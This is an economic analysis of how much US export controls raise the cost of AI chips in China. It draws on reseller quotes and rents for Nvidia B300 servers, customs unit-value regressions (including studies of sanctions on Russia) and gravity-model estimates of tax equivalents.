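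The choice of US price matters even more in June. The Chinese price of $1.1 million is 175% above the US price of $400,000, but only 100% above the $550,000 that Reuters had reported for a B300 server in the US two months earlier. The two reports may not describe the same machine, since several companies build servers around the B300 with different amounts of memory. The $400,000 could also be an older price. Using $550,000 for both months, and converting the June price of RMB 8 million at the April rate instead of taking the reported $1.1 million, the gap rose from 86% in April to about 113% in June. With each report's own US price, the gap would appear to have doubled, from 86% to 175%.

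The late-2025 figure is the least robust in the table. If the RMB 4 million included value-added tax, the price before tax was about $518,000 and the gap was 4%, which freight and a dealer's margin alone could explain. So by this measure, the ban on the B300 may have added almost nothing to what a buyer paid at the time, though the buyer still went without support and took on risk.

The A100 figure from 2024 is negative. The controls can't have made computing cheaper in China, so the US rent was a poor guide to what Chinese tenants would have paid without them. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* attributes the old discount on rents to plentiful smuggled supply. That explains why the controls didn't push rents up, but not why rents started lower than in the United States. Chinese data centres may have had lower costs or accepted thinner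 margins. If eight A100s would have rented for $5 an hour in China without the controls, then a rent of $6 is a price gap of −40% and a denial wedge of 20%.

Chinese prices for other products also rose in 2026, though the reports don't give a US price for all of them. The Financial Times found that A100 servers had risen from about RMB 200,000 in late 2025 to as much as RMB 600,000 by mid-2026. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run AI models, rose from about RMB 50,000 to as much as RMB 130,000. The yuan prices are more reliable here than the dollar ones, since the Tom's Hardware article converts the same RMB 600,000 to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in the next.

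### Quotes and completed sales

Almost all of these are asking prices. Caijing's reporter followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers to resell and didn't close a deal. The broker once joined 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another broker. When he did find a seller with a server in stock, the seller would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery, so nobody could buy just one server at the quoted price. Some buyers weren't real either, and one sent him bank statements that turned out to be fake.

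It's hard to say how far this distorts the price. Sellers usually ask for more than they get, which would make the gap look too large, but a fraudulent seller has reason to advertise a low price, which would make it look too small. Several brokers may also be passing round the same offer, so ten matching quotes could amount to one piece of evidence. Sellers may not even have any stock. Fang (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relays a South China Morning Post report that gives a black-market price of $3 million. In the same report, Shenzhen resellers say that they have no B300 servers left and that buyers have to settle for older chips. If so, $3 million is an asking price for a server that nobody could deliver, and the true shadow price could be higher or lower.

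The market is also thin, at least for small buyers. One of Caijing's sources, who works for a company that buys servers for Chinese firms, said that orders through more regular channels start at 128 servers, whereas the published quotes are for single servers. A company that buys in bulk may pay much less per server, and if most of the computing goes to such companies, the single-server price is not typical of the market.

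Caijing saw a purchase contract, which is better evidence than a price quote. The contract, which a source sent on 8 September, was for B300 servers at RMB 10.3 million each including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Servers in stock cost over RMB 15 million that month, at least 46% more. Before tax, the contract price is about RMB 9.1 million ($1.36 million), which is 147% above the US price. This is about half the gap that the price for immediate delivery implies.

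Why would anyone pay RMB 15 million when a contract for 10.3 million was available? Part of the answer is impatience, but the contract also gave the seller an easy way out. If the seller sold the servers to someone else, it had to refund the buyer with interest and pay a penalty of 30% of the contract price, about RMB 3.1 million. A seller who broke the contract and sold at RMB 15 million would still have come out about RMB 1.6 million ahead:

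15 − 10.3 − 3.1 = 1.6

The broker told Caijing that the servers in stock had reached the market because sellers had broken earlier contracts in this way. A seller who agreed to RMB 10.3 million would therefore probably deliver only if prices fell. A buyer who needed the server had to expect to pay more, and might have got nothing by suing, because Caijing doubts that Chinese law would protect contracts for goods of irregular origin. Reliable delivery in September probably cost between the two prices.

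The contract also shows how tax can make a price appear to rise. In early August, the same source had quoted $1.35 million, or about RMB 9.06 million, for later delivery, and Caijing concludes that the price rose by RMB 1 million in a month. But the September price includes tax, and the report doesn't say whether the August one did. If it didn't, the pre-tax price rose only from RMB 9.06 million to RMB 9.12 million.

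One set of financing documents concerning Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, comes close to recording a completed sale, though the company disputes their accuracy. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a Beijing company called Lingmeixin borrowed RMB 200 million from a bank to buy 32 B300 servers, which it then rented out under a contract signed in August. The loan comes to RMB 6.25 million per server, or about $940,000. Banks rarely lend more than the price of what they finance, so Lingmeixin probably paid at least that much, which would be at least 70% above a US price of $550,000. This estimate doesn't depend on a reseller's word.

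### The US price as a reference

The controls may have lowered the US price, but the effect on the gap is probably modest. If a US server would have cost $605,000 without the controls instead of $550,000, a $3 million quote would be 396% above the US price rather than 445%. This difference matters less than the disagreement over what a US server costs.

The Chinese quotes may also reflect demand from outside China. According to Stan, a Shenzhen vendor of Nvidia chips said his customers include Russians and Iranians. Their countries also face US restrictions. If enough of them buy in Shenzhen, they push up the price for Chinese buyers too, and part of the gap is then due to restrictions on other countries.

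A more serious problem is that the US price may be less than a buyer would have to pay to get a server today. Colette Kress of Nvidia said in November that demand far exceeded supply. A manufacturer that charges less than the market would bear has to make some customers wait, and an American company in the queue would pay more than $550,000 to have its server now. The Chinese price is for a server in stock, so it includes the value of immediate delivery, which the US price might not. Rents provide a way to check this.

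### The case for using the quotes anyway

Despite these faults, the resale prices are hard to dismiss. The asking price of a B300 server rose from about RMB 4 million in late 2025 to over RMB 17 million in October 2026. If every server sold for 30% less than its asking price, these figures would be too high, but prices would still have risen fourfold. The rise would be an illusion only if sellers had asked for roughly the true price in 2025 and four times the true price a year later.

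The timing of the price increase also fits tighter enforcement. Pan and colleagues' sources said prices rose sharply after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker and Nvidia partner, in March 2026. But demand was also growing quickly, so timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase the controls caused.

Journalists who worked separately also got similar numbers. Reuters and Caijing agree on about RMB 7 million as the upper price in April, and the Financial Times's figure of over 8 million for June falls between Caijing's prices for April and September. On 3 August the Chinese technology site Leiphone ran the headline *B300半年涨三倍* (a threefold rise in half a year). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million on 9 November, between Caijing's $2.5 million in October and the Washington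 Post's $3 million. The journalists may well have spoken to some of the same traders, who could share a mistaken idea of the market, but a single dishonest seller couldn't have produced this series.

The series is therefore good evidence that the gap was small in late 2025, around 100% by June 2026 and several times larger by the autumn. It is much weaker evidence that the November gap was 400% rather than, say, 250%.

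### What rents imply about the price of a server

A server is worth the rent that it will earn. If an owner can rent it out for T years and then sell it, its price should be the sum of the yearly rents after running costs, plus the final resale value, each discounted at an interest rate r because later money is worth less:

price = rent₁ ÷ (1 + r) + rent₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + (rent_T + resale value) ÷ (1 + r)^T

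According to Fang, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At that rate, eight chips rented for every hour of the year earn 8 × 8,760 × $7.19, or about $504,000, and take about six years to earn $3 million. If the rent arrives at the end of each year and is discounted at 10%, its present value takes nine and a half years to reach $3 million. The owner also has to pay for electricity, a building and staff, and can't expect a tenant for every hour.

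Six years is a long but plausible time for an AI chip. The A100 was six years old in 2026, and Chinese buyers were paying more for it than in 2025. But by then it earned far less per hour than newer chips, while the calculation assumes that the B300's rent never falls. A buyer who pays $3 million must either expect to earn much more than US rents or need the server for work worth much more.

The US price looks strange for the opposite reason. At $7.19 an hour, a server that costs $550,000 earns back its price in 13 months. To see how odd this is, it helps to rewrite the relation for a single year, in a form that economists call the user cost:

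annual rent = running costs + price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value)

If interest is 10% and a $550,000 server loses 30% of its value each year, the server has to earn $220,000 a year on top of its running costs, or about $3.14 per chip-hour. The actual rent is more than twice that. Running costs and idle time account for some of the difference, and investors may expect rents to fall. The rest suggests that a US server is worth more than $550,000 to anyone who can get one, as we would expect from Kress's remark about demand.

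Reversing the same formula gives an estimate of what a US server would cost if its price matched its rent, and of the gap between that price and a Chinese price of $3 million.

| Assumption about US rent | Implied value of a US server | Gap against $3 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| None; use the reported price | $550,000 | 445% |
| $7.19 an hour, of which running costs and idle time take 30% | $0.88m | 240% |
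| $7.19 an hour, no running costs or idle time | $1.26m | 138% |
| $10.85 an hour, no running costs or idle time | $1.90m | 58% |

The last rent, an "implied" $10.85 per B300 chip-hour on 28 November, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two measures of the US rent for the same chip in the same month thus differ by half. The bottom two rows overstate the US server's value because they assume that running a data centre costs nothing. Even the second row, the most realistic of the three estimates from rents, nearly halves the gap. Both the 30% and the rate at which the server loses value are guesses. Still, an analyst who uses a US list price during a shortage is likely to overstate how much the controls add to a Chinese buyer's costs.

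### Rents in China

Chinese rents are harder to find than server prices. Pan and colleagues reported that in April the rent for a B300 server had gone as high as RMB 190,000 a month on a one-year contract. With eight chips and 730 hours in a month, this is about $4.76 per chip-hour. A server cost RMB 7 million at the time, or 37 months of that rent. The user-cost formula with the same 10% and 30% gives a required rent of about $5.85 per chip-hour before running costs, so rents in China could nearly support the high price of a server in April.

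At a later price of $3 million, the formula requires a rent of about $17 per chip-hour, 3.6 times the April maximum. Fang reports that Chinese B300 rents have risen almost 10% since mid-November alone, but doesn't give their level. Without it, no one can tell whether tenants now pay enough to justify a $3 million server or whether sellers are quoting more than the server can earn.

Moonshot's disputed contract might seem to settle the matter. It values the rental of 32 servers at RMB 432 million, about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350% more than the US rate. That looks like a rental gap nearly as large as the hardware gap. But Stan's account of the contract doesn't include its length, and everything depends on it:

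- If the contract runs for one year, the rent is about $29 per chip-hour, nearly four times the October US rent of $7.72.
- If it runs for three years, the rent is about $9.60, or 25% above the US rent.
- If it runs for five years, the rent is about $5.80, or 25% below it.

A five-year contract would come to RMB 225,000 a month per server, only 18% above the highest rent that Pan and colleagues found in April. If $2 million is 350% more than the US figure, the US figure is about $450,000, which is close to both the US purchase price of a B300 server and a year's rent at US rates. The 350% could therefore compare one year's rent in each country, which would make it a rental gap, or several years' rent in China with a US purchase price, which would not.

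The best same-date comparison is from mid-2026. A Financial Times survey found that rents for AI chips in China then matched or exceeded US ones, according to Tom's Hardware. The rental gap was therefore zero or somewhat above it, while the hardware gap was at least 100%. If a server in each country were worth the same multiple of its yearly rent, the two gaps would be equal:

hardware price ratio = rent ratio × (years of rent a Chinese buyer pays ÷ years of rent a US buyer pays)

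Rents were equal in the two countries but hardware prices were twice as high in China, so Chinese buyers were paying the equivalent of twice as many years of rent as US buyers. They may have expected rents to rise as enforcement tightened, or expected to use each server for longer because a replacement would be hard to get. Both result from the controls and belong in the wedge for a company that buys servers rather than renting them. But some of the difference may come from US servers selling below their market value and from Chinese asking prices that few people paid, neither of which raises the cost of computing in China.

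Rents can also lag behind server prices. A data centre that bought its servers at RMB 4 million each can afford to charge less than one that paid RMB 15 million, and a tenant with a long contract keeps the old rent until the contract expires. An average of rents across China would therefore understate what a new tenant has to pay. Rents on new contracts are a better measure, because in a competitive market even an owner who bought servers at the lower price would charge new tenants the going rate.

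For a company that rents its computing, the rental gap is closer to the denial wedge than the hardware gap is, because the company pays rent for each hour of use. If it could find a server to rent, such a company faced a far smaller price gap in June than the reseller quotes suggest. A company that had to own its hardware, perhaps to keep its data in its own building, faced the hardware gap of 100% or more.

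## Unit values in customs records

Customs offices record the value and quantity of traded goods. Dividing value by quantity gives a unit value, a rough measure of price. Unlike a reseller's quote, a unit value comes from goods that crossed a border. Economists have used unit values to estimate tariff equivalents for ordinary regulations and to measure what Russia pays for goods under Western export controls. For AI chips, however, this method can produce a negative tariff equivalent, which would imply that the controls made chips cheaper.

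### How the regression works

Suppose the unit value of a controlled good shipped to the target country rises from $100 to $150 after the controls begin. Over the same period, the unit value of that good shipped elsewhere rises from $100 to $120, presumably for reasons unrelated to the controls. The target country's price has risen 25% relative to the price elsewhere, because 150 ÷ 120 = 1.25.

A regression makes this comparison for thousands of goods and many countries at once:

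log(unit value) = b × restriction + effects of product, origin, destination and time + error

The restriction variable is 1 for controlled goods shipped to the target country after the controls begin, and 0 for everything else. The other effects allow for the fact that a lathe costs more than a bearing, that German lathes cost more than Chinese ones, and that prices change over time for everyone. Because the regression uses logarithms, the analyst has to convert b into a percentage:

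tariff equivalent = exp(b) − 1

In the example, b is 0.223 and the tariff equivalent is 25%. The calculation doesn't need a trade elasticity, which is its main advantage over estimates from missing trade. Its main drawback is that it can't give a tariff equivalent for a complete ban, because the regression covers only goods that still trade and so have a price.

### Results for ordinary regulations

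Gourdon, Cadot and van Tongeren (2018), in *Estimating Ad-Valorem Equivalent of Non-Tariff Measures*, applied this approach to health rules, technical standards, border formalities and quantity limits in 86 countries. They counted how many measures applied to each product instead of using a yes-or-no variable. For machinery and electrical equipment, all the measures together were equivalent to a tariff of about 6%, an average that includes products with no measures. Where machinery faced quantity limits, those limits were equivalent to a 7.9% tariff.

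Two of the three economists had tried the method in 2016 with data on regulations in 65 countries and also found average tariff equivalents in single digits. These were well below older estimates, most of which came from quantities instead of prices. One explanation they offered was that many countries had phased out quotas and similar limits. The rules that remain mostly add the cost of testing or adapting a product. A price regression also misses the harshest rules, which shut a product out completely.

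The 2018 paper added a regression for quantities. A safety rule can raise the price of imported toys and still increase sales, because parents trust the toys more. The price regression measures the cost of complying with the rule, and the quantity regression shows whether the extra demand outweighs it. In about half of the results for health and technical rules, imports were higher with the rules. Quantity limits raised prices and reduced imports, as expected. A regression on the value of trade could have missed both effects, because value barely changes when a 10% rise in price causes a 10% fall in purchases.

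Both regressions are useful for export controls too, because a shortage should raise the price and lower the quantity. If the unit value falls instead, the analyst has reason to suspect that the mix of goods has changed.

Gourdon and colleagues warn that a quota may not raise unit values if importers hold the licences, because the price declared to customs may not include the quota rent. That price could even fall if the importers can bargain with foreign sellers.

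### What Russia pays

Since 2022 a coalition that includes the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan has restricted exports to Russia. China hasn't joined, so Chinese firms can sell Russia their own goods openly, and Chinese customs records the sales. The prices in these records show what it costs Russia to depend on its remaining suppliers.

The best-known estimates come from two Bank of Finland economists, Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From Sanctions to Price Surges*. They first compared sanctioned with non-sanctioned goods shipped to Russia from all the countries in their data, before and after the invasion of Ukraine. They then looked at China and Turkey separately and compared prices charged to Russia with prices charged to other destinations. Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports that the price of sanctioned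 Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% from 2021 to 2024. For other destinations, the increase was 9%. The relative rise is therefore about 72%:

1.87 ÷ 1.09 − 1 = 72%

The 87% is a median across products, so a few extreme cases can't have pulled it up. One such case is tapered roller bearings, whose unit value nearly quadrupled. The 72% is approximate because the median product for Russia may not be the same as the one for other destinations.

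The value of Chinese exports of ordinary ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the unit value doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). Someone who saw only the value of trade would have wrongly concluded that Russia was getting more bearings.

Sanctioned Turkish goods sold to Russia also became 25% to 55% more expensive compared with other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, which reports that the method was slightly different. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, had earlier found similar results for both countries with a simpler comparison of the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023. The median Chinese price rose by 78% for Russia and 12% for other buyers, a relative rise of 59%. The Turkish figures were 80% and 19%, a relative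 rise of 51%. She had data on only 34 Chinese product lines and 82 Turkish ones, and most of the quantities were in kilograms, a poor unit for machinery.

Export controls may not have caused all of this price increase. Korhonen and Simola found that some countries also charged Russia more for non-sanctioned goods. Payment problems and the risks of trading with a country at war could explain that, and they would also raise the price of sanctioned goods. Comparing sanctioned with non-sanctioned goods removes these general costs and gives a smaller number. Ma reports that, overall, prices of sanctioned products were 40% higher than prices of non-sanctioned ones.

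Even the 40% is open to dispute. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) ran a unit-value regression on some 11 million observations from 2020 to mid-2024 to compare what Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same origin. The prices Russia paid for goods from countries outside the coalition rose by about 22%, and by nearly as much for non-sanctioned goods as for sanctioned ones. The exception was a short list of strategic goods that Russia uses in its weapons, whose prices rose by 122%. If this is right, the controls raised prices sharply only for the goods Russia needed most.

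The 122% rise also depends on where along the route one measures the price. It is the rise in the price on arrival in Russia, which includes freight and insurance. At the exporter's border, the coefficient for the same strategic goods was 0.37, a rise of only 45%. In principle, freight and insurance account for the difference, but Russia's records often disagree with those of its trading partners, so some of it may be error.

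### The Kyiv School of Economics tracker

The highest figures come from the same list of strategic goods, which the coalition calls the "common high priority" (CHP) list. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published by the Kyiv School of Economics, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. They find a premium below 50% for most of the war when they compare what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price.

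Both figures can be right. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $1, higher prices from other countries bring the world average to $3, and Russia pays $4. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but 33% more than the world average. Risinger and Hilgenstock also point out that Russia's non-Chinese suppliers charge it little or no premium for the two groups of goods with the highest trade value.

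To get these numbers, they calculated a price per item for each good and month, and capped it at the 90th percentile of world prices to limit the influence of errors. They then averaged the premiums, giving more weight to goods that Russia buys in large numbers. They say the results depend heavily on such choices, and they make no claim about cause.

Their 300% isn't directly comparable with the increases in the other studies, because it is a level. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods or bought in smaller quantities. If that premium had been 80%, a rise of 122% would have taken it to 300%:

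1.80 × 2.22 = 4.0

The 80% is hypothetical, but it shows that the tracker's figure and Emlinger and Lefebvre's could describe roughly the same change. The part the controls could have caused would then be at most 122%.

Integrated circuits are in the list's top tier because Russia needs them for precision weapons and makes few of its own. Surprisingly, their Chinese premiums in the tracker are among the smallest of any group. One possible reason is that the more sought-after chips go through Hong Kong. Hong Kong replaced most of the coalition's sales in the codes for processors and miscellaneous integrated circuits, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips it sells are still Western. A premium charged by Hong Kong traders wouldn't appear in a comparison based on mainland China's exports. Alternatively, the average may be misleading because the mix of chips in it has changed.

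### When the best chips leave the average

Russia's change of suppliers shows the problem on a large scale. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the war, goods from sanctioning countries cost Russia 78% more than goods in the same product code from elsewhere. A Russian firm that used to buy a German part for $178 might now buy a Chinese one, which has gone up from $100 to $122. The firm pays 31% less than before, probably for a worse part, even though the Chinese price has risen by 22%. Emlinger and Lefebvre avoid this problem by comparing only goods from the same origin. That doesn't help if the mix of goods changes within a single origin and product code, as it is likely to under the chip controls.

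In one example, a customs code covers an advanced chip and a basic one, and a country imports 100 of each. The exporting country then bans sales of the advanced chip, and buyers who switch to the basic chip push its price up by 25%.

| | Advanced chips | Basic chips | Unit value | Change |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before the ban | 100 at $20,000 | 100 at $2,000 | $11,000 | |
| Complete ban | none | 100 at $2,500 | $2,500 | −77% |
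| Leaky ban | 10 at $100,000 | 100 at $2,500 | $11,364 | +3% |

Under the complete ban, the regression gives a tariff equivalent of −77%, as it would for a large subsidy, but no chip has become cheaper and the advanced one isn't available at any price. The estimate under the leaky ban is in one way worse, because it looks reasonable. The advanced chip costs five times as much as before and the basic one 25% more, but an analyst who sees only the unit value would conclude that the ban had hardly any effect.

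The bias was in the opposite direction for the textile quotas, because they shifted imports towards more expensive garments. In *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, Hayakawa (2024) draws the same contrast with older studies of quotas and minimum standards, and suggests that the US controls may be "a kind of maximum quality standard".

His results and those of Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, show how this works in real trade data. The table converts their unit-price coefficients for exports to China with the usual formula. All the coefficients account for price changes for the same product in other markets.

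| Exports to China | Event | Coefficient b | exp(b) − 1 | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| US processors | October 2022 controls | −0.19 (not significant) | −18% | Hayakawa |
| US memory chips | October 2022 controls | 0.43 | 54% | Hayakawa |
| US amplifier chips | October 2022 controls | −0.46 | −37% | Hayakawa |
| US chipmaking equipment | Listing of SMIC | −0.58 | −44% | Hayakawa |
| US chipmaking equipment | October 2022 controls | −0.50 | −40% | Hayakawa |
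| Korean memory chips | October 2022 controls | −0.32 | −28% | Hayakawa |
| Korean memory chips | October 2022 controls | −0.43 | −35% | Kim and Cho |

Most of the coefficients are negative, most clearly for chipmaking equipment. The United States restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020 and added the wider controls in October 2022. The coefficients for these two events combined imply a unit value about 66% lower than it would otherwise have been. Hayakawa attributes the fall after the SMIC listing to China buying more of the cheap machines that make older chips, in place of expensive ones for advanced chips. The quantity of machines rose at the same time, which is consistent with this explanation.

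Kim and Cho found that the unit price of Korean memory chips fell by about 35% while the number of chips hardly changed, and they conclude that Korean firms shifted to lower-value products. Price cuts on the same chips could have produced the same figures, so unit values alone can't distinguish the two explanations. But it would be odd for Korean firms to cut their prices in China by a third, compared with other markets, just as the controls were making advanced chips scarcer there.

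Hayakawa finds no significant change in the price of US processor exports and infers that the quality of the chips didn't change either. That inference seems too strong, because the 95% range around his estimate runs from −38% to 10%, which is consistent with a large shift in the mix. These exports are also a poor guide to Nvidia's chips, most of which come from Taiwan. For Taiwan's exports under the code he uses for GPUs, Hayakawa found a price change of −10% after August 2022, which was also not significant. But those exports probably included Nvidia's slower chips for China, so they were partly a different product. The code also covers a broad range of computer parts, and Korea records some of its memory products under it.

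The method can also overstate the tariff equivalent. After the invasion of Ukraine, the unit value of US processors shipped to Russia rose about fifteenfold in Hayakawa's data, which would imply a tariff equivalent of more than 1,400%. Scarcity may explain part of the rise, but the quantity had fallen by almost 99%, and a few unusual shipments can determine the average when so little trade remains.

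### When a unit value is a good stand-in for a price

Unit values are most informative when the goods in a customs code are much the same. That is roughly true of a code for one type of bearing but not of a code for processors. Finer national codes help only a little. Kim and Cho matched Korea's ten-digit codes to the US list of controlled goods, but they couldn't find codes for the two entries that cover advanced AI chips and the computers containing them.

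A narrow customs code isn't enough if the product it covers keeps changing. Bearings in 2024 were probably much like bearings in 2021, whereas Nvidia's legal product for China went from the H800 to the H20 and then the H200. Allowing the H200 loosened the controls, but if Chinese buyers switched to it from the weaker H20, the average price of a recorded chip would have risen, and a regression would have wrongly indicated a tighter restriction. An analyst could avoid this by tracking the price of one chip model, but only while that model is on sale.

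The trade also has to appear in the records at the price the buyer pays. A smuggler has good reason to hide a B300 server or misstate its value, whereas Chinese firms have no legal reason to hide shipments of their own bearings to Russia. Even an honest declaration may predate the resale markup. If a data centre in Malaysia imports a server for $550,000 and a reseller later sells it in Shenzhen for $3 million, the only customs record may be the Malaysian one, which does not include the premium.

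## Gravity models and the missing trade

Even when customs records contain no usable price, they may show a shortfall in trade, which an economist can convert into an equivalent tax. For US chip exports to China, the published estimate is about 4% to 7%, while resale quotes for B300 servers imply 400% or more. The figures differ partly because the missing-trade estimate averages the controls' effect over much trade that they don't restrict.

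### From trade flows to a tax

Gravity models are named by analogy with Newton's law of gravitation, but the modern version starts with buyers' choices. UNCTAD's *Partial equilibrium trade policy analysis with structural gravity*, a chapter in a guide for trade analysts, derives it in a few steps.

Buyers in country j treat chips from each exporting country as a different product and divide their budget among them. Their spending on chips from country i is

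spending = E_j × (p_i × t_ij ÷ P_j)^(1 − σ)

E_j is total spending on chips by buyers in country j, and p_i is the factory price in country i, adjusted for quality. Trade costs multiply that price by t_ij, which is 1.1 if they add 10%. P_j is an index of the prices these buyers pay across all suppliers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Because σ is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so higher trade costs reduce spending on chips from country i.

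Each exporter's sales to all countries must add up to its output. This condition determines the factory price, and putting that price back into the first equation gives the gravity equation:

trade from i to j = (Y_i × E_j ÷ Y) × [t_ij ÷ (Π_i × P_j)]^(1 − σ)

Y_i is the exporter's output and Y is world output. The first bracket is what trade would be without trade costs. A country that makes 10% of the world's chips would then supply 10% of every country's chip purchases. The second bracket adjusts this for trade costs. Π_i measures how hard it is for the exporter to sell to the world as a whole, and P_j measures how hard it is for the importer to get chips from anywhere.

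If only the United States restricts its sales, t_ij rises for US chips and Chinese buyers turn to other suppliers. If every supplier faces the same restriction, P_j rises too, and the ratio of t_ij to P_j stays the same. A gravity model therefore measures how much harder it has become to buy from one country than from others, and can miss a barrier they all share.

Nobody observes Π_i and P_j directly. Researchers replace them, along with output and spending, with fixed effects, which are constants that the regression estimates for each group of observations. For a single exporter that sells many products to many countries, the equation becomes

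trade = exp(product–month effect + destination–month effect + destination–product effect + b × control)

The product–month effects remove worldwide changes, such as a slump in memory chips. The destination–month effects remove changes common to everything China buys, and the destination–product effects remove lasting differences, such as a country's consistently high purchases of processors. The control variable is the same 0-or-1 marker as in the unit-value regressions, so b measures the change in controlled exports to China that the fixed effects don't account for.

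An invented example shows what the regression does.

| US exports | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled products to China | 100 | 66 |
| Other semiconductor products to China | 100 | 80 |
| Controlled products to other countries | 100 | 110 |
| Other semiconductor products to other countries | 100 | 100 |

Controlled exports to China fell by 34%. Other exports to China fell by 20%, so controlled exports fell by 17.5% relative to them (66 ÷ 80 = 0.825). In other countries, controlled exports rose by 10% relative to other exports. Controlled exports to China were therefore 25% lower than expected (0.825 ÷ 1.10 = 0.75). Economists call this a triple difference because it compares products, destinations and dates. The coefficient b is the natural logarithm of 0.75, or −0.288.

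The last step is to find the tax that would also have multiplied trade by 0.75. If the trade elasticity is e, a tax multiplies the value of trade by (1 + tax)^(−e). Setting this equal to exp(b) gives the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for bans, now written in terms of b:

tax = exp(−b ÷ e) − 1

With an elasticity of 5, the tax is 5.9%. In terms of the first equation, e is σ if the recorded value of trade excludes the tax, and σ − 1 if the value includes it. UNCTAD applies the same conversion to trade agreements, which in one well-known estimate raised trade between their members by 114%. At the same elasticity, this increase is equivalent to removing a tariff of about 16%.

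### Flows that fall to zero

For decades, most researchers estimated the gravity equation by applying least squares to the logarithm of trade. Zero has no logarithm, so this method discards every flow that has stopped. Suppose a country exports ten products to China, each worth 100, and a ban stops five of them and leaves the others unchanged. The regression uses only the five remaining flows, so its estimated effect is zero, although trade has halved.

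Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2022), in *The Log of Gravity at 15*, review the alternative that they recommended in 2006, which is Poisson regression. Statisticians designed it for counts, but it also works for the value of trade. It keeps trade in dollars and chooses b so that the errors cancel out over the controlled flows:

sum of (actual trade − predicted trade) = 0

In the example, five flows of 100 and five of zero average 50. The regression therefore predicts 50 instead of the 100 it would have predicted without the ban, a fall of 50%.

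Logarithms cause a second problem when trade becomes more erratic. Suppose China used to receive chips worth 100 every month. Licences now arrive irregularly, so it receives 50 one month and 150 the next. The average is still 100, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to about 87. Least squares therefore estimates a fall of 13%, while Poisson regression estimates no change.

Neither method gives a finite estimate for a complete ban. If every controlled flow to China is zero, the fit keeps improving as b falls, so the best value of b is minus infinity and the equivalent tax is infinite. Santos Silva and Tenreyro say that current software handles such cases, but it can't make the estimate finite. They also warn that the usual significance tests are invalid in gravity models with three sets of fixed effects unless the researcher corrects them. The equation above has three sets, so a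 result that only just passes the usual test deserves some suspicion.

### US exports after four waves of controls

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, applied this method to the chip controls and converted the results into export-tax equivalents. Their working paper, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 six-digit HS codes, with 13 for chips and other finished products, 17 for chipmaking equipment and 2 for wafers. Hong Kong and Macao count as part of China.

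They identify four waves of controls that applied to the whole of China and leave out measures against individual companies such as Huawei. The June 2020 wave affected one chip code, and the August 2022 wave affected five. The October 2022 controls and the revision that took effect in November 2023 each affected 11 chip codes and five equipment codes. For each wave, the triple difference compares controlled products shipped to China with the same products shipped elsewhere and with uncontrolled semiconductor products shipped to China.

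US chip exports to China fell by 21.6% in the Poisson regression and by 36.1% in the least-squares one. US equipment exports didn't change significantly. The next table compares the paper's export-tax equivalents, which come from a simplified formula, with those from the exact formula above.

| Estimate | Formula | e = 3 | e = 5 | e = 7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisson, −21.6% | As published | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
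| Poisson, −21.6% | Exact | 8.4% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Least squares, −36.1% | As published | 12.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Least squares, −36.1% | Exact | 16.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

The elasticity of 5 is a standard value for manufactured goods, not an estimate for AI chips.

The gap between 21.6% and 36.1% likely arises because least squares gives the same weight to a percentage fall in a small product code as in a large one, while large flows dominate a Poisson regression. More erratic shipments could also have lowered the least-squares estimate. Stopped trade can't explain the gap, because Bonnet and colleagues tested whether US exporters became less likely to sell a chip product to China at all and found no sign of it.

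The preferred Poisson estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a 39% fall in exports to no change, equivalent to a tax of between zero and about 10% at an elasticity of 5. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The paper's charts also show US chip exports to China declining from the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls of October 2022, so those controls could not have started the decline. Exports to the rest of the world stayed fairly stable, so the decline was specific to China. The paper reports no earlier trends in other countries' exports, but that check doesn't cover US exports.

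Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year, in the Poisson regression and by 22.7% in the least-squares regression. The effect was largest for the European Union (139%), followed by Singapore (94%) and Japan (65%), while Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38%. The paper converts the two average increases into implicit export subsidies. Its text gives a range of 13% to 28%, but the highest figure in its table is 22.1%. At an elasticity of 5, the table gives 13.2% for the Poisson estimate and 4.5% for the least-squares estimate, while the exact formula gives 9.7% and 4.0%.

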